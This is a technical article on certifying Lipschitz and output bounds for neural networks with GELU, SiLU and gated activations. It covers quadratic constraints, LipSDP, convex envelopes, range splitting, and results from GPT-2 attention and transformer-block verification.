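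ELU has slope γeˣ for negative x. Xu and Sivaranjani print γ as the lower limit on the slope for every input range, but for γ ≤ 1 the correct limit is γeˡ when l, the lower end of the range, is negative. With the printed limit and the usual γ = 1, the analysis would treat the whole network as linear, and all three variants of the algorithm would return the same bound. The reported bounds differ, so the experiments evidently used another rule.

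### What the ranges gained in experiments

The gains are largest for deep networks and small input sets. The leaky ReLU experiment by Xu and Sivaranjani, mentioned in the section on slopes between 0 and 1, tested three networks with 128 neurons per layer on input balls of decreasing radius around one point. The table shows the bounds from their tightest variant. The last row gives the size of the gradient at the centre, which no valid bound can go below.

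| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1,800,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 85,000 | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 60 layers, shrinking the radius from 1/5 to 1/25 lowers the bound by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, probably because of feedback between ranges and slopes. Short ranges in the early layers give narrow slope intervals, which give small Lipschitz bounds, which keep the later ranges short. If the early ranges are too long, the Lipschitz bounds grow instead, and the later ranges lengthen until they no longer exclude any slopes.

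The same all-or-nothing pattern appeared in a second experiment with ELU, which is curved on one side, although Leaky ReLU's fixed slopes might exaggerate it. Xu and Sivaranjani generated 20 random ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers and computed a local bound for each on a ball of radius 1. They compared these with global bounds from LipSDP, run ten layers at a time with global slope limits. In 12 networks, the local bound was below 0.01, while the global bound ranged from 0.24 to 1,760. In the other eight, the local bound was between 0.15 and 2.2 times the global one, and in five of them it was larger.

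A local bound can exceed a global one because ECLipsE-Gen-Local fixes each layer's multipliers before accounting for most of the later layers, whereas LipSDP optimises ten layers together. On a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the local bound was 0.00005 and took about 11 minutes to compute, while the global bound was 443 and took about 10 minutes. The closed-form variant took 1.2 seconds but gave a looser bound of 28,903.

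On trained networks the gain is much smaller. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an ELU classifier for handwritten digits with a penalty on its gradients, then certified how far each of 20 images could move without changing class. Their average certified distance was 6.1 times the distance given by the product of the weight norms. The ranges account for a factor of only about 1.6. On a ball of radius ½, all 20 images have the same bound, 59.96, so the ranges no longer matter, and this bound is already 3.9 times smaller than the norm product of 236.4. Shrinking the ball gives the remaining improvement.

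Hashemi and colleagues compared local and global Lipschitz bounds for one image and a ReLU classifier trained to be robust. The local bound was 6.75 and the global one 14.38, so using the local bound roughly doubled the certified change per pixel, from 0.028 to 0.059. Because the local bound depends on the size of the input set, they used bisection to find the largest perturbation that the bound for that size could certify.

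Hamelbeck and Schiffer found that input ranges barely tightened the bound for recurrent networks. They trained 100 tanh networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks and bounded how much the last output can change with the inputs and the starting state. For one-step sequences, the certified bound without input ranges was less than 1 per cent above the steepest change that a gradient search found. For long sequences, it was about 30 per cent above. Restricting the inputs to [−1, 1] lowered the certified bound by 1.1 per cent on average.

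They explain that tanh is steepest at zero, so the most sensitive inputs already lie inside the permitted range. A range around zero can raise tanh's lower slope limit but leaves the upper one at 1. GELU is steepest at √2, so restricting its inputs to [−0.5, 0.5] lowers its upper slope limit from 1.129 to 0.868. Ranges around zero should therefore help GELU more. But none of the three sets of experiments includes GELU or SiLU, and the gain would depend on the pre-activation values that training produces.

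Hashemi and colleagues also prove that a feedback loop stays in its assumed range. Their example is an unstable two-state system controlled by a small ReLU network. They assume that the state lies in a box, compute slope limits for that box, and use them to find an energy function that does not increase in one step from any point in the box. Then they take the largest ellipsoid of constant energy that fits inside the box. A state that starts in the ellipsoid can't leave it, so the assumption holds at every later step. Their method works for boxes that extend up to 0.669 from the origin in each coordinate.

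The argument also applies to GELU, with a separate rule for the slope limits. The same argument could provide the lower limit on the input that the weakened Zames–Falb multipliers need.

### Constraints at a single input

Unlike a Lipschitz bound, which compares two inputs, a certificate that a score never crosses a threshold concerns one input at a time and can use any inequality that holds between x and y = φ(x).

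The simplest comes from the sector. Since y = xs with s between 0 and 1,

y(y − x) = −x²s(1 − s) ≤ 0.

The output therefore lies between 0 and x.

The lowest point of the dip gives a second constraint, y ≥ −0.170 for GELU and y ≥ −0.279 for SiLU. The sector constraint alone would allow an output of −5 at x = −5.

The distance from ReLU gives a third. For negative x, ReLU is 0 and the distance is −φ(x). For positive x, ReLU is x, and the identity φ(x) − φ(−x) = x makes the distance −φ(−x). In both cases the distance is −φ(−|x|), which runs from 0 to the depth of the dip. For GELU,

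max(0, x) − 0.170 ≤ y ≤ max(0, x).

The lower half is equivalent to two linear inequalities, y ≥ −0.170 and y ≥ x − 0.170. The upper half already follows from the sector.

An analyst can also introduce a separate variable for ReLU's output and treat GELU as ReLU minus an unknown error between 0 and 0.170. Every constraint for ReLU at a single input then applies to the new variable, including the copositive multipliers that are invalid for GELU. This adds one variable per neuron, and the proof must hold for every error in that range.

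This is more worthwhile for larger input sets, because the error has a fixed size while the slack in a slope constraint grows with the range. For GELU inputs in [−10, 10], the slope constraint measured from the origin leaves an uncertainty of 12.6 in the output at x = 10, while bounding the distance from ReLU leaves an uncertainty of 0.170.

The order reverses on [−0.1, 0.1], where GELU's slopes lie between 0.42 and 0.58. These slope bounds leave an uncertainty of 0.016 at x = 0.1, while the ReLU comparison leaves 0.1 even when combined with the sector. On a range [−a, a], the two methods leave the same uncertainty at the endpoints when a is about 0.33 for GELU and 0.54 for SiLU.

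Adding the ReLU comparison to the slope constraint never loosens a certificate, but replacing the slope constraint with it does when the input set is small. With 100 neurons and output weights of 0.1, for example, the unknown differences between the activation and ReLU can add up to 1.7, however small the input set is. The comparison also doesn't help with Lipschitz bounds, because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes.

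A fourth constraint uses the smoothness of the curve near zero. Write

φ(x) = x/2 + x·h(x),

where h is Φ − ½ for GELU and σ − ½ for SiLU. The ratio h(x)/x is largest at zero, where it equals 0.399 for GELU and 0.25 for SiLU, and it falls steadily as |x| grows. If |x| ≤ R, then

x/2 + ax² ≤ y ≤ x/2 + kx²,

with k the value at zero and a = h(R)/R. Both parabolas are quadratic constraints and need no new variables. ReLU satisfies no such upper bound near zero because of its corner.

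The last constraint compares two neurons and uses the fact that φ(x) − x/2 is even. Reflecting one of the two points through zero and applying the slope limits gives

(y₁ − y₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/2)² ≤ r²(x₁ + x₂)²,

where r is 0.629 for GELU and 0.600 for SiLU. If two neurons receive opposite inputs, the right side is zero and the constraint forces y₁ − y₂ = x₁, which is exactly true. The sector would allow anything from 0 to 2x₁ for positive x₁.

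### Writing the activation as a product

Another way to capture the shape of the curve is to keep the factor s as a variable of its own. Each neuron then satisfies

y − xs = 0, with s = Φ(x) or s = σ(x).

This is an exact quadratic equality, so its multiplier may have either sign. It replaces the non-monotone function with a product and the factor s, which never decreases and has slopes in [0, 0.399] for GELU and [0, 0.25] for SiLU.

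Constraints for monotone functions therefore apply to s without a loop shift, once we subtract ½ so that the function is zero at zero. For several neurons at one input and any doubly hyperdominant matrix Q,

hᵀQ(kx − h) ≥ 0, where h = s − ½.

Since h is odd, Q may also have positive off-diagonal entries. It is enough that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise in its column.

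This adds an extra variable for each neuron. A one-input LMI for a network with n₀ inputs and n neurons has n₀ + n + 1 rows, and adding s raises this to n₀ + 2n + 1. For a network with many more neurons than inputs, this roughly doubles the number of rows, so factorising the matrix takes about eight times as long if it is dense.

For a single neuron, the extra variable adds no information. The sector constraint on h bounds h/x between a and k, and multiplying by x² gives the two parabolas again. On [−3, 3], the lower parabola for GELU has its minimum at −0.376, so the S-procedure with the product and this sector certifies y ≥ −0.376, while the true minimum is −0.170. On [−10, 10], the certified bound drops to −1.25. The direct constraint y ≥ −0.170 is simpler and stronger, and should stay in the LMI alongside the product.

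Any gain must come from comparing the factors of different neurons, and it must exceed the gain from the reflected constraint above, which adds no variables. The product form is also better suited to bounding output sets than to proving Lipschitz bounds, because the equality contains y only to the first power. A Lipschitz proof has to cancel Δy², and would still need the slope constraint to do so.

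Results from global optimisation are a further reason for caution. *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber, 2022) compares two ways of enclosing GELU and SiLU between a convex function below and a concave function above. The first bounds the sigmoid or error function, then uses those bounds to enclose the product. The second bounds the activation as a whole. On [−3, 3] the first enclosure is visibly looser for both functions.

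They attribute this to the dependency problem. The variable x appears twice in xσ(x), but the separate steps treat the two appearances as if they varied independently. With the best possible convex and concave bounds on Φ and the standard inequalities for a product, the lower bound on GELU over [−3, 3] is about −1.67. The quadratic constraints keep more of the link between x and s, so they give a lower bound of −0.376.

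### Envelopes and linear bounds

The convex envelope of a curve over an input range is the largest convex function that lies on or below the curve, and the concave envelope is the smallest concave function that lies on or above it. The region between them is the smallest convex set that contains the graph over that range.

Wilhelm and colleagues derive both for GELU and SiLU. Each function is concave before its first inflection point, convex between the first and second, and concave after the second. If the input range contains both inflection points, the concave envelope is the straight line between the end points. The convex envelope has three pieces: a line from the left end that meets the curve at a tangent point, the curve itself up to a second tangent point, and a tangent line from there to the right end.

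For GELU on [−3, 3], the tangent points are at about x = ±0.976. The lower boundary falls with slope −0.077 from the left end to the first tangent point, follows GELU through its minimum to the second tangent point, and then rises with slope 1.077 to the right end. The upper boundary is the line x/2 + 1.496.

Finding the tangent points takes time because it requires solving an equation numerically. On [−3, 3], Wilhelm and colleagues needed 249 microseconds to compute GELU's envelopes, compared with 135 for the step-by-step method. For SiLU, the times were 1.41 and 0.19 microseconds. In their random networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, the envelopes gave tighter enclosures of the network's output for both activations.

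Linear bounds replace the curved boundaries with one straight line below and one above, because straight lines take less computation than curves to pass through many layers. CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) uses such bounds, and Hashemi et al. adapt it to compute their ranges.

For any slope m, the smallest and largest values of φ(x) − mx on [l, u] are the intercepts of valid lower and upper lines with that slope. These values occur at the ends of the range or where φ′(x) = m. For GELU on [−3, 3] with m = ½, the intercepts are 0 and 1.496. A program can find these lines for any differentiable activation, without a formula designed for each one, provided that it rigorously encloses the solutions of φ′(x) = m.

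No quadratic constraint can improve on the envelopes for proving a linear inequality in the input x and output y of a single neuron. Any such inequality that holds on the graph also holds on the smallest convex region containing the graph, which the envelopes describe exactly. For example, the envelopes give −0.170 for GELU's minimum on [−3, 3], while the parabola gives −0.376.

Quadratic constraints do better when many neurons share a limited budget of input change. Take 100 GELU neurons that each receive one coordinate of the input, let the input vector have length at most 0.5, and let the output be one tenth of the sum of the neurons' outputs. The best upper line for each neuron on [−0.5, 0.5] is x/2 + 0.0957. Adding these lines gives an output bound of

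0.25 + 10 × 0.0957 ≈ 1.207.

The bound allows every neuron to be as far above x/2 as it would be at ±0.5, although the squares of all 100 inputs can add up to at most 0.25. The parabola y ≤ x/2 + 0.399x² uses that sum directly and gives

0.25 + 0.399 × 0.25/10 ≈ 0.260.

The true maximum, to three decimals, is also 0.260.

Envelopes also don't bound the difference between two outputs in terms of the difference between their inputs, so they can't replace slope constraints in a Lipschitz proof. The slope constraint doesn't require an input range, whereas GELU has no concave envelope over the whole real line, because any concave function that stays above it for large positive inputs must fall below it for large negative ones.

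### Splitting the range

Every constraint that depends on a range becomes tighter if the analyst splits the range and treats the pieces separately. Branch-and-bound methods automate this. In the version for global optimisation that Wilhelm and colleagues describe, the algorithm bounds the quantity of interest on each piece, discards pieces that can't contain the worst case, and splits the rest again.

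With ReLU, a verifier can split a neuron's range at zero, and the neuron is then exactly linear on each side. Because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons, splitting gives an exact answer given enough computing time. No finite number of splits makes GELU linear, but narrower pieces reduce the error. On a piece of width w inside the convex part of the curve, the gap between GELU's envelopes is at most 0.1w², so halving the piece divides the largest possible gap by four. Wilhelm and colleagues observe this quadratic shrinkage for whole networks too.

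Slope intervals shrink only in proportion to w, so Lipschitz bounds improve more slowly. For GELU(2x) − GELU(x) with |x| ≤ 0.25, the slope intervals give:

| Equal pieces | Lipschitz bound | Excess over the true 1.040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.430 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 1.235 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 1.136 | 0.096 |

Each halving removes about half of the remaining excess.

Splitting the input range works well with one input, but halving the range of each of d inputs gives 2ᵈ pieces. Splitting the pre-activations of selected neurons avoids that growth at first, because a proof may need only a few splits. For GELU, −0.752 is a useful place to split, because the function is monotone to the right of it and its output stays between −0.170 and 0 to the left. Each piece needs its own certificate, so using thousands of pieces is practical with linear bounds, which are quick to recompute, but not with a semidefinite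 programme that takes ten minutes to solve.

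## Certifying transformer blocks with GELU, SiLU and gated units

Transformers surround the activation with two operations that the earlier examples lacked, attention and normalisation. Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) writes a block of the language model GPT-2 as two steps. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector x, and the block updates it by

x′ = x + attention(LN(x₁), …, LN(xₙ))

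x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′)).

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention mixes information between tokens. The MLP, or feedforward part, then treats each token separately:

MLP(z) = W₁φ(W₀z + b₀) + b₁.

The activation φ acts only between the two weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, z has 768 entries and the hidden layer has 3,072 neurons. GPT-2 uses the tanh approximation of GELU, and the safe slope interval [−0.129, 1.129] also holds for it.

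### A GELU block with its residual connection

Leaving normalisation aside for now, consider the block z + MLP(z). The first term is the residual connection, which carries the input past the MLP unchanged. To certify a Lipschitz bound of √ρ, LipSDP needs a non-negative diagonal T that makes this matrix negative semidefinite:

- top row: (1 − ρ)I − 2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ and (α + β)W₀ᵀT + W₁
- bottom row: (α + β)TW₀ + W₁ᵀ and −2T + W₁ᵀW₁

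The residual connection adds I to the first block of the plain one-layer LMI and W₁ to its off-diagonal blocks. The proof is the same and doesn't use the sign of α. For GPT-2 small, the matrix has 3,840 rows regardless of text length, because the MLP processes one token at a time. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* also covers both plain and residual networks, but for activations that sort or reflect.

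The alternative is to add norms. Luo and colleagues give the standard bound for a residual block, which is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the branch. This bound doesn't account for cancellation between the branch and the residual connection. For the one-neuron block z − φ(z), it is 2 with ReLU and 2.129 with GELU. The LMI gives the exact constants, 1 with ReLU and 1.129 with GELU.

GELU's excess of 0.129 comes entirely from its negative slope, because the block's slope is 1 − φ′(z), which is largest where φ falls fastest. The slope of z + φ(z) is largest where φ rises fastest, and the LMI and the norm bound both give 2.129. The lower slope limit is therefore most useful in a residual block whose branch opposes its input.

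### What layer normalisation gives

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by √(u² + ε), where u is their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias to each entry. The small constant ε, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. An analyst can absorb the gain and bias into W₀ and b₀, which leaves an output z with

Σzₖ² ≤ d,

where d is the width. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies explanations of what a network computes, uses this identity to bound each output entry by √(d − 1) times its gain, measured from its bias. (The bound is slightly below √d because the entries also sum to zero.) The limit doesn't depend on depth or on how loose the earlier bounds were. Ranges therefore can't grow without limit from layer to layer, as they did in the deep networks of the previous section.

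For a neuron with weight row w and no bias, the pre-activation lies between −‖w‖√d and ‖w‖√d. At width 768, √d is about 27.7. GELU is monotone only above −0.752, so this bound guarantees that a neuron stays in the monotone range only if ‖w‖ is below about 0.027. For SiLU the limit is about 0.046. A row norm of 0.027 means weights of about 0.001 each, but initial weights commonly have a scale of 0.02. That gives a row norm of about 0.55 and a pre-activation range of ±15.4, which is wide enough to include every slope GELU can take.

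This range is a worst case, reached only when z points exactly along w. If z pointed in a random direction, the pre-activation would typically have magnitude about ‖w‖, or 0.55, which is well inside the monotone range. Ranges computed around an actual input can therefore be far narrower than those derived from normalisation alone.

The bound on Σzₖ² is also a quadratic constraint, and it limits all the neurons together. If W₀ has norm 1 and there are no biases, the squares of the pre-activations sum to at most 768, so at most 1,358 of the 3,072 neurons can be in the range where GELU decreases. A certificate about a single input can use this bound, but LipSDP can't because it works only with differences.

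Differences need a constraint of their own, since in GPT-2 the residual connection carries x while the MLP reads z = LN(x). Layer normalisation without its gain and bias is the gradient of the convex function d√(u² + ε), so it is monotone in the vector sense, unlike GELU. If √(u² + ε) is at least s throughout a convex set of tokens, any two tokens in the set satisfy

Δzᵀ(Δx − sΔz) ≥ 0.

Adding this constraint with its own multiplier gives a single LMI for the MLP, its normalisation and its residual connection. For GPT-2 small, this LMI has 4,608 rows. If the tokens are unrestricted, s is only √ε ≈ 0.003 and normalisation can multiply differences by up to 316, so a useful certificate must exclude tokens whose entries are nearly equal.

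### Gated units have no slope interval

Many recent language models replace the plain MLP with a gated unit. SwiGLU, the usual choice, computes

W₂(SiLU(W₁z) ∘ Vz),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For one hidden neuron with a = w₁ᵀz and b = vᵀz, the output is y = SiLU(a)·b. Its slope is b·SiLU′(a) in the direction of a and SiLU(a) in the direction of b. Neither is bounded, so no slope interval holds for all inputs and LipSDP doesn't apply. *Hista and Numca* (2026) makes the same observation about the unit's Jacobian, then restricts the inputs to a bounded set, where a Lipschitz constant exists.

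Suppose |b| ≤ B. If b is never negative, the slope of y in a lies in [−0.1B, 1.1B], which is SiLU's slope interval scaled by B. If b can have either sign, the interval becomes [−1.1B, 1.1B]. Because this interval is symmetric about zero, it no longer gives any information about whether y rises or falls with a, and LipSDP's bound reduces to the rescaled norm product described earlier.

The residual block u − SiLU(u)·b shows the effect. When b is between 0 and 1, the block's slope in u has absolute value at most 1.1. When b is between −1 and 1, the bound rises to 2.1, and the slope reaches it, up to rounding, at b = −1 and u ≈ 2.4.

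The dip in SiLU no longer widens the slope interval here, because even a ReLU gate has the symmetric interval [−B, B]. Only the upper slope limit matters, and it makes the interval 10 per cent wider than ReLU's for SiLU and 13 per cent wider for GELU. The loop shift doesn't help, because multiplying a monotone function by a b of unknown sign destroys its monotonicity again.

Layer normalisation supplies the bound B. With a row norm of 1 at width 768, |b| can reach 27.7 and the slope in a can reach about 30.5, so the size of the gate matters much more than the extra 10 per cent from the activation's slope.

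### Quadratic constraints for the product

A quadratic constraint can describe a product directly, which makes gated units less awkward than the missing slope interval suggests. Write h = SiLU(a). For a certificate about a single input, the equation

y − hb = 0

is already an exact quadratic equality. If h and b lie in known ranges, products of the range limits add further inequalities, such as (h − h₋)(b − b₋) ≥ 0, where h₋ and b₋ are the lower limits. The usual slope, sector and range constraints link h to a. (The factored form of SiLU would turn y into a product of three terms and require another variable.)

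A Lipschitz bound compares two inputs. The difference between two products splits exactly into

Δy = b̄Δh + h̄Δb,

where b̄ and h̄ are the averages of the two values of b and of h. Give the two terms names, p and q. If b lies in [b₋, b₊] and h in [h₋, h₊], then

(p − b₋Δh)(p − b₊Δh) ≤ 0

(q − h₋Δb)(q − h₊Δb) ≤ 0.

These are incremental quadratic constraints, and SiLU's slope constraint still links Δh to Δa. The analysis then needs three variables for each hidden neuron instead of one.

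The second constraint keeps most of its sign information because SiLU never falls below −0.279. If a can reach 5, h̄ lies between −0.279 and 4.97, so y almost always moves in the same direction as b. For the small unit SiLU(x)·x with |x| ≤ 1, the constraints with local slope limits certify a bound of 1.659, which is the true Lipschitz constant. Using only the slope limit 1.1 and |SiLU(x)| ≤ |x| gives a bound of 2.1.

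Norm bounds use the same split. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) bounds the Euclidean norm of each elementwise product of two vectors by the largest absolute entry of one times the Euclidean norm of the other. This is tighter than multiplying the two Euclidean norms, and the row norms of the weights bound the largest entry.

The paper also proves that normalising the input can give a gated unit a global Lipschitz constant. Without biases, the norm of the unit's Jacobian is at most a constant L₁ times ‖z‖, where z is the normalised input. As a token gets larger, ‖z‖ levels off at √d and the normalisation becomes less sensitive to changes in the token, so the product of ‖z‖ and this sensitivity stays bounded. The paper's bound grows with √d, and the argument also covers squared ReLU. For ordinary layer normalisation with ε = 10⁻⁵, the same calculation gives about 4,400L₁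 over all tokens and 27.7L₁ over tokens whose standard deviation is at least 1.

### Transformers trained with enforced Lipschitz bounds

Instead of certifying a finished model, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weights throughout training so that the model always had a known bound. They made every operation Lipschitz continuous:

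- They removed layer normalisation and the other stabilising steps.
- They replaced the baseline's squared ReLU with GELU/1.1289, which is non-expansive.
- They replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average, 23/24 of x and 1/24 of the block's output in a model with 24 residual connections.
- They divided attention scores by the dimension of the attention head rather than its square root, and attention outputs by 3.

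After each training step, an operation reduced any weight-matrix norm above a chosen maximum. Training mostly used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, so one step can't push the weights far past the limit. The bounds use the root mean square of each token's entries and take the largest value over the tokens.

The rescaled GELU still isn't monotone, but these bounds only multiply and add norms, so they don't need it to be.

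A small transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60 per cent validation accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. The larger experiments used 145 million parameters and text from the internet:

| Model | Weight norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
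| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Enforced | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Enforced | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Enforced | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline required four times as many tokens and a bound too large to certify anything. The limits did stabilise training, since the same architecture diverged without them. The small activations in the last row suggest that the model operates far from the worst case its bound describes. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work.

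Their formula for the MLP contains a small error. It divides the product of the weight norms by 1.1289, although the rescaled GELU already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The division is valid for bounding the size of the MLP's output, because |GELU(x)| ≤ |x|, but not for bounding its sensitivity to changes in the input. With weight norms of 1, correcting the formula raises the bound from 10 to about 10.6. The larger bounds increase by less than a factor of 4.3.

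### Conic certificates for GPT-2 attention

Ataei takes the opposite approach and tightly certifies one part of a trained model, a single attention head. The head scores every token against a query from the token being updated, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and averages the tokens' values with those weights. The certificate bounds how far the head's output can move in one chosen direction when each normalised token varies in a small ball.

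The attention score is the difficult step because it multiplies two varying tokens. The method introduces a matrix of all pairwise products of the unknowns and requires it to be positive semidefinite. This is the standard semidefinite relaxation of a quadratic problem, and its dual searches for multipliers, as the S-procedure does. An exponential cone, another convex set that solvers can handle, bounds the exponentials in the attention weights from below, and straight lines bound them from above. Ataei proves that the certificate's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius.

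The experiments used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and five short prompts to compare the certificate with CROWN and with α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of CROWN's lines. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeds the worst case found, as a fraction of how far the output can move. The worst case is exact when the query is fixed.

| Query | Perturbation, share of token norm | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
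|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons. It took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one, while CROWN took about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. It also needs more computation as the context grows. At thirteen tokens, the matrix has about 2,500 rows and one solve takes over six minutes.

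GELU appears only in a separate experiment on whole blocks, which measures how loose CROWN is and doesn't certify the block by conic methods. Ataei approximates a block linearly at the actual input and studies the remainder, which comes from curvature and products. Linear bound propagation handles one operation at a time, so it adds up the largest error of each operation, even though no single input produces all those errors at once. (The linear bounds in the previous section's 100-neuron example were loose for the same reason.) On 132 test cases, the predicted bound from summing errors this way is too large by a median factor of 140. In the cases with the smaller perturbations, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum.

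Ataei leaves extending the conic method through multiple layers to future work, and no published semidefinite or quadratic-constraint certificate appears to cover a whole transformer block with GELU or SwiGLU. The verifiers that handle whole transformers use other relaxations. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) passes linear bounds from layer to layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closer because it describes sets with polynomials and uses a mixture of quadratic and linear bounds for each GELU neuron, but it relaxes the neurons one at a time.

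### The activation's share of the looseness

In norm-based bounds, the activation's share is small. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) bounds a transformer block's sensitivity to its input by

ζ²(1 + η)(1 + λ),

where ζ is the Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation, η that of the MLP and λ that of attention. The activation affects only η, so replacing ReLU with GELU at the same weights raises the whole bound by less than 13 per cent. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and no restriction on the tokens, ζ² alone is about 100,000.

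Gated units give a similar result. *Spike No More* (2023), a study of training instability, bounds the Jacobian of a SwiGLU layer with random weights. The bound's constant contains a factor of 2.1, evidently the sum of 1.1 for SiLU's slope and 1 for the size of its output. A ReLU gate would lower this factor by 5 per cent, to 2.

Attention is harder to bound because, as Luo and colleagues note, ordinary dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Its sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. One of the local bounds they quote, by Castin and others, is at least √(3n) times the norm of the value weights for n tokens. At 1,024 tokens, that factor is about 55, not counting any contribution from the attention scores.

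With both weight norms at the limit of 16, an MLP has a Lipschitz bound of 256, and its residual connection multiplies the running bound by (23 + 256)/24 ≈ 11.6. Twelve MLPs therefore account for roughly 13 of the 264 orders of magnitude in the 10²⁶⁴ bound. Almost all the rest must come from attention. The attention bound in Newhouse and colleagues grows with the square of the activation norms, which also grow from block to block.

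Without the division by 1.1289, GELU would let each MLP stretch differences by up to 1.1289 times as much, and the larger activations would loosen the attention bounds in all later blocks. Together, these effects would multiply this total by at most 1.1289^144. That is less than 8 orders of magnitude, or about 3 per cent of the total's exponent.

In the block-level experiment on GPT-2, the GELU operations and the products of attention weights with values together make up 79 to 92 per cent of the predicted sum of errors when CROWN's relaxation counts the attention weights as one operation. Ataei doesn't separate these two contributions, so GELU's share could be large.

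But these errors depend on curvature rather than on the sign of the slope. A neuron contributes roughly half the activation's second derivative times the square of the pre-activation's range, and GELU's second derivative is largest at zero, where the function is increasing. A monotone activation with the same curvature would contribute the same error. The same effect occurs in layer normalisation, which involves no activation. Bounding its variance one coordinate at a time overstates the variance's second-order change by a factor of 767 at width 768.
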